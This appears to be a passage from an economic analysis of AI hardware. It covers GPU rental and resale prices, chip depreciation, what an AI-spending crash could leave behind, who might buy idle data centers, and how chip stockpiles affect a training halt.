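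High token prices can also make it worth replacing old chips if electricity is the bottleneck. A kilowatt of B200s produces about 4.2 million more tokens an hour than a kilowatt of A100s, and buying the B200s costs $1.43 an hour. If tokens sell for more than about 34 cents per million, an owner who can't get more power would make more money by replacing working A100s, provided new chips are available and the building can cool them. This helps explain why cloud companies retire chips that still work, and why the same chips might stay in use longer in a slump.

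### What rents and used prices show

Amazon rented out an A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020. Zeoli found A100s renting for $1.02–1.58 an hour in September 2026, still around three times their running cost of about $0.40. In August, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029.

Rents for the newer H100 fell and then partly recovered. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 as capacity sold out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Comparing one kind of price with the other can show a rise or fall that didn't happen. H100 rents rose again in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300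 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

This is good evidence that old chips are useful when computing is scarce, but much weaker evidence that they would be useful in a bust, because even the October 2025 low came during a boom in AI spending. If rents fell 70% a year, as the price of network capacity did after the telecom bust, an A100's rent would fall from $1.30 an hour to $0.39 in one year, just below its running cost. An H100's would fall from $2.75 to $0.83 after one year and $0.25 after two.

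Used chips sell for little compared with what they could earn in rent. Cao and colleagues price a used A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory at $5,800. Rented out at $1.30 an hour for 70% of the year, it would earn about $5,500 after running costs, so it would pay for itself in roughly a year. Prices are probably this low both because buyers don't expect these rents to last and because it is hard to find a powered rack and a customer.

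Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to used prices:

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here t is the chip's age in months, and a β above 1 means the chip loses value faster as it ages. A 16-gigabyte V100 fell from $10,000 at launch to $60 by March 2026, and a 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 to $1,900. For the A100, τ is 61.7 and β is 4.66. Extending this curve to March 2028 gives a price of about $10, which is hard to believe for a chip that CoreWeave has rented out until 2029. The curve describes past prices well but shouldn't be used as a forecast.

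The resale market is also too thin to be much of a guide to large sales. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that companies rarely move a rack once they have installed it, and that loan agreements bar CoreWeave and two similar firms from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Rajgopal adds that prices swing with shortages and gluts, and that specialized equipment can be worth much more to its owner than to any buyer.

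### Why the overhang could be poor

TechCentral.ie argues that the telecom crash left useful cables, whereas a collapse in AI demand would leave warehouses of servers burning electricity and losing value. The loss of value is a much stronger objection than the electricity use, because owners can switch idle servers off. Unlit fiber remained useful, but a chip that sits idle for five years has to compete with chips several generations newer.

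How fast that happens depends on how quickly new chips improve. *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* argues that it will happen slowly, because the power draw of Nvidia's chips has risen from 300 watts to as much as 1,200, which it takes as a sign that efficiency gains are running out. But output has risen faster than power. At peak, a B200 does 2.4 times as much arithmetic per watt as an A100, a gain of about 24% a year. In the Llama test above, it produced only 1.4 times as many tokens per watt.

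At that pace, an A100 stays competitive for a long time. But Nvidia advertises much larger gains for its newest systems on some tasks. If a new chip cut the full cost of generating a million tokens tenfold, from 18 cents to 1.8, its owners could charge less for those tokens than an A100's owner would pay for electricity alone.

Few companies would buy those new chips in a slump deep enough to idle data centers, though, so the idled chips would become obsolete more slowly. Most would also have several years of physical life left. Zeoli calculates that when the number of installed chips grows 50% a year, 61% of them are no more than two years old.

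### Whether better algorithms help old chips

Better algorithms could get more out of installed chips, somewhat as coherent receivers did with old fiber. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing, improves about sixfold a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. Anthropic also reports that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

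A large cluster of six-year-old chips could train a model close to the 2026 frontier, if its owner could connect the chips well enough. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 25,000 A100s one year, or 100,000 of them three months.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the past gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware and far below an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. But one A100 can do 10¹⁶ operations in about half a minute, so the finding is a reason for caution about small experiments and only weak evidence against reusing an idle data center.

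Memory and software support are more serious limits. The 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't fit in one V100's memory, so Cao and colleagues wrote software that spreads a model's layers over as many as 80 of the chips. It worked, but each V100 produced only about 12 tokens a second. At the chip's rated 300 watts and the Swiss electricity price, electricity alone would cost $1.32 per million tokens, while the market price for those tokens was $0.88. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, electricity would cost less than a cent per million tokens, against a market price of 10 cents. Cao and colleagues report lower running costs for the large model, but their figures imply that a V100 uses less than a fifth of an A100's power, which is hard to reconcile with the chips' ratings.

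Owners of such chips can't count on new software either. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming tools in August 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said software can keep old hardware productive for longer, but the V100 results support that only for small models.

Better algorithms make idle chips more useful to society but do little to make them profitable. They help new chips at least as much as old ones. If a new method cuts the computing needed for each task to a sixth, the running cost per task falls to a sixth on both the A100 and the newer B200. The same number of chips will stay busy only if people want six times as many tasks. If they want twice as many, two-thirds of the chips will sit idle.

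### Who might buy the assets

The consultant Vish Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that a crash like the fiber bust could bring investors huge losses. Nandlall expects the possible winners to include utilities and infrastructure funds, which could buy cheap assets to power the next phase of growth.

This is plausible for buildings, substations and power plants, which last for decades and suit owners who can wait. A sale would also let old chips run profitably at lower prices. If half of the A100's $0.36 an hour for space goes toward the cost of the building, and a new owner who paid 10 cents on the dollar cuts that half by 90%, the chip's shutdown price falls from 11 cents per million tokens to 7.

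Utilities could also lose out. POTs and PANs' *After the AI Crash* predicts that electric and water companies would be left with equipment they had built for data centers and would pass the cost on to households and other customers. Such a utility might be able to buy a data center cheaply, but its regulator could well object.

Lenders may end up owning the chips even if they don't want them. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to Elon Musk's company xAI that lets the lenders take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it out until they recover their money. If each GPU rented for $2.75 an hour, with Zeoli's running cost and 70% utilization, the lenders would recover the $25,000 they lent per GPU in less than two years. If rents fell 70%, they would need almost ten years, longer than most of the chips would probably stay in service. A cluster also needs far more attention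 from new owners than fiber did. McNulty warns that its value depends on the engineers who know its quirks, and they could leave.

### How old chips would delay sales of new ones

In the worked example, nobody buys a new B200 while the price stays below 18 cents per million tokens, and chips already installed can keep the price below that level until demand catches up with their capacity. Because racks rarely move, most of the competition with new chips would come from cheap rental hours, and only a little from used cards.

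The length of the delay depends on how much capacity is idle, how fast use grows and how quickly old chips leave service:

years of delay = log(capacity ÷ use) ÷ log(yearly growth in use ÷ share of capacity that survives each year)

Suppose a crash leaves three times as much capacity as people need, and use then grows 30% a year. If the chips lasted forever, as fiber nearly does, use would take 4.2 years to catch up with capacity. If a sixth of the chips left service each year, it would take 2.5 years, or 1.9 years if use grew 50% a year. Because chips leave service sooner, chip makers would wait much less time for new orders than Atlantic cable makers did, when 12 years passed without a new cable.

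Some customers would buy new chips sooner, because a company that is short of electricity or needs very fast answers may not be able to use an A100, however cheap it is.

### Stockpiles during a training halt

A halt in training could leave developers with many more chips than they had when it began. In the earlier example, the industry starts with 40 units of training chips, a stock that would normally grow 50% a year. If companies kept buying at the usual rate through a three-year halt, they would have 135 units when it ended and could immediately train with 3.4 times as much hardware as before. If algorithms had also doubled in efficiency each year, the first new models could use the equivalent of 27 times the computing available before the halt.

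Stockpiling would be expensive. A B200 bought for $75,000 doesn't wear out in storage, but if price-performance improved 30% a year, new hardware with the same computing power would cost about $34,000 after three years. A company would accept that loss only if it expected a short halt or feared a shortage afterward. Without stockpiling, the jump would be smaller, though owners could still switch inference chips to training if they gave up the income from inference.

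A large stock of chips could also end the halt sooner. With 100,000 A100s, a developer that broke the agreement could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. With 300,000 it would need one month, which leaves inspectors and rivals less time to notice and respond. Knowing that the others could do this, each participant might resume training before they did. An agreement that limits training but not chip purchases would therefore probably become harder to keep each year.
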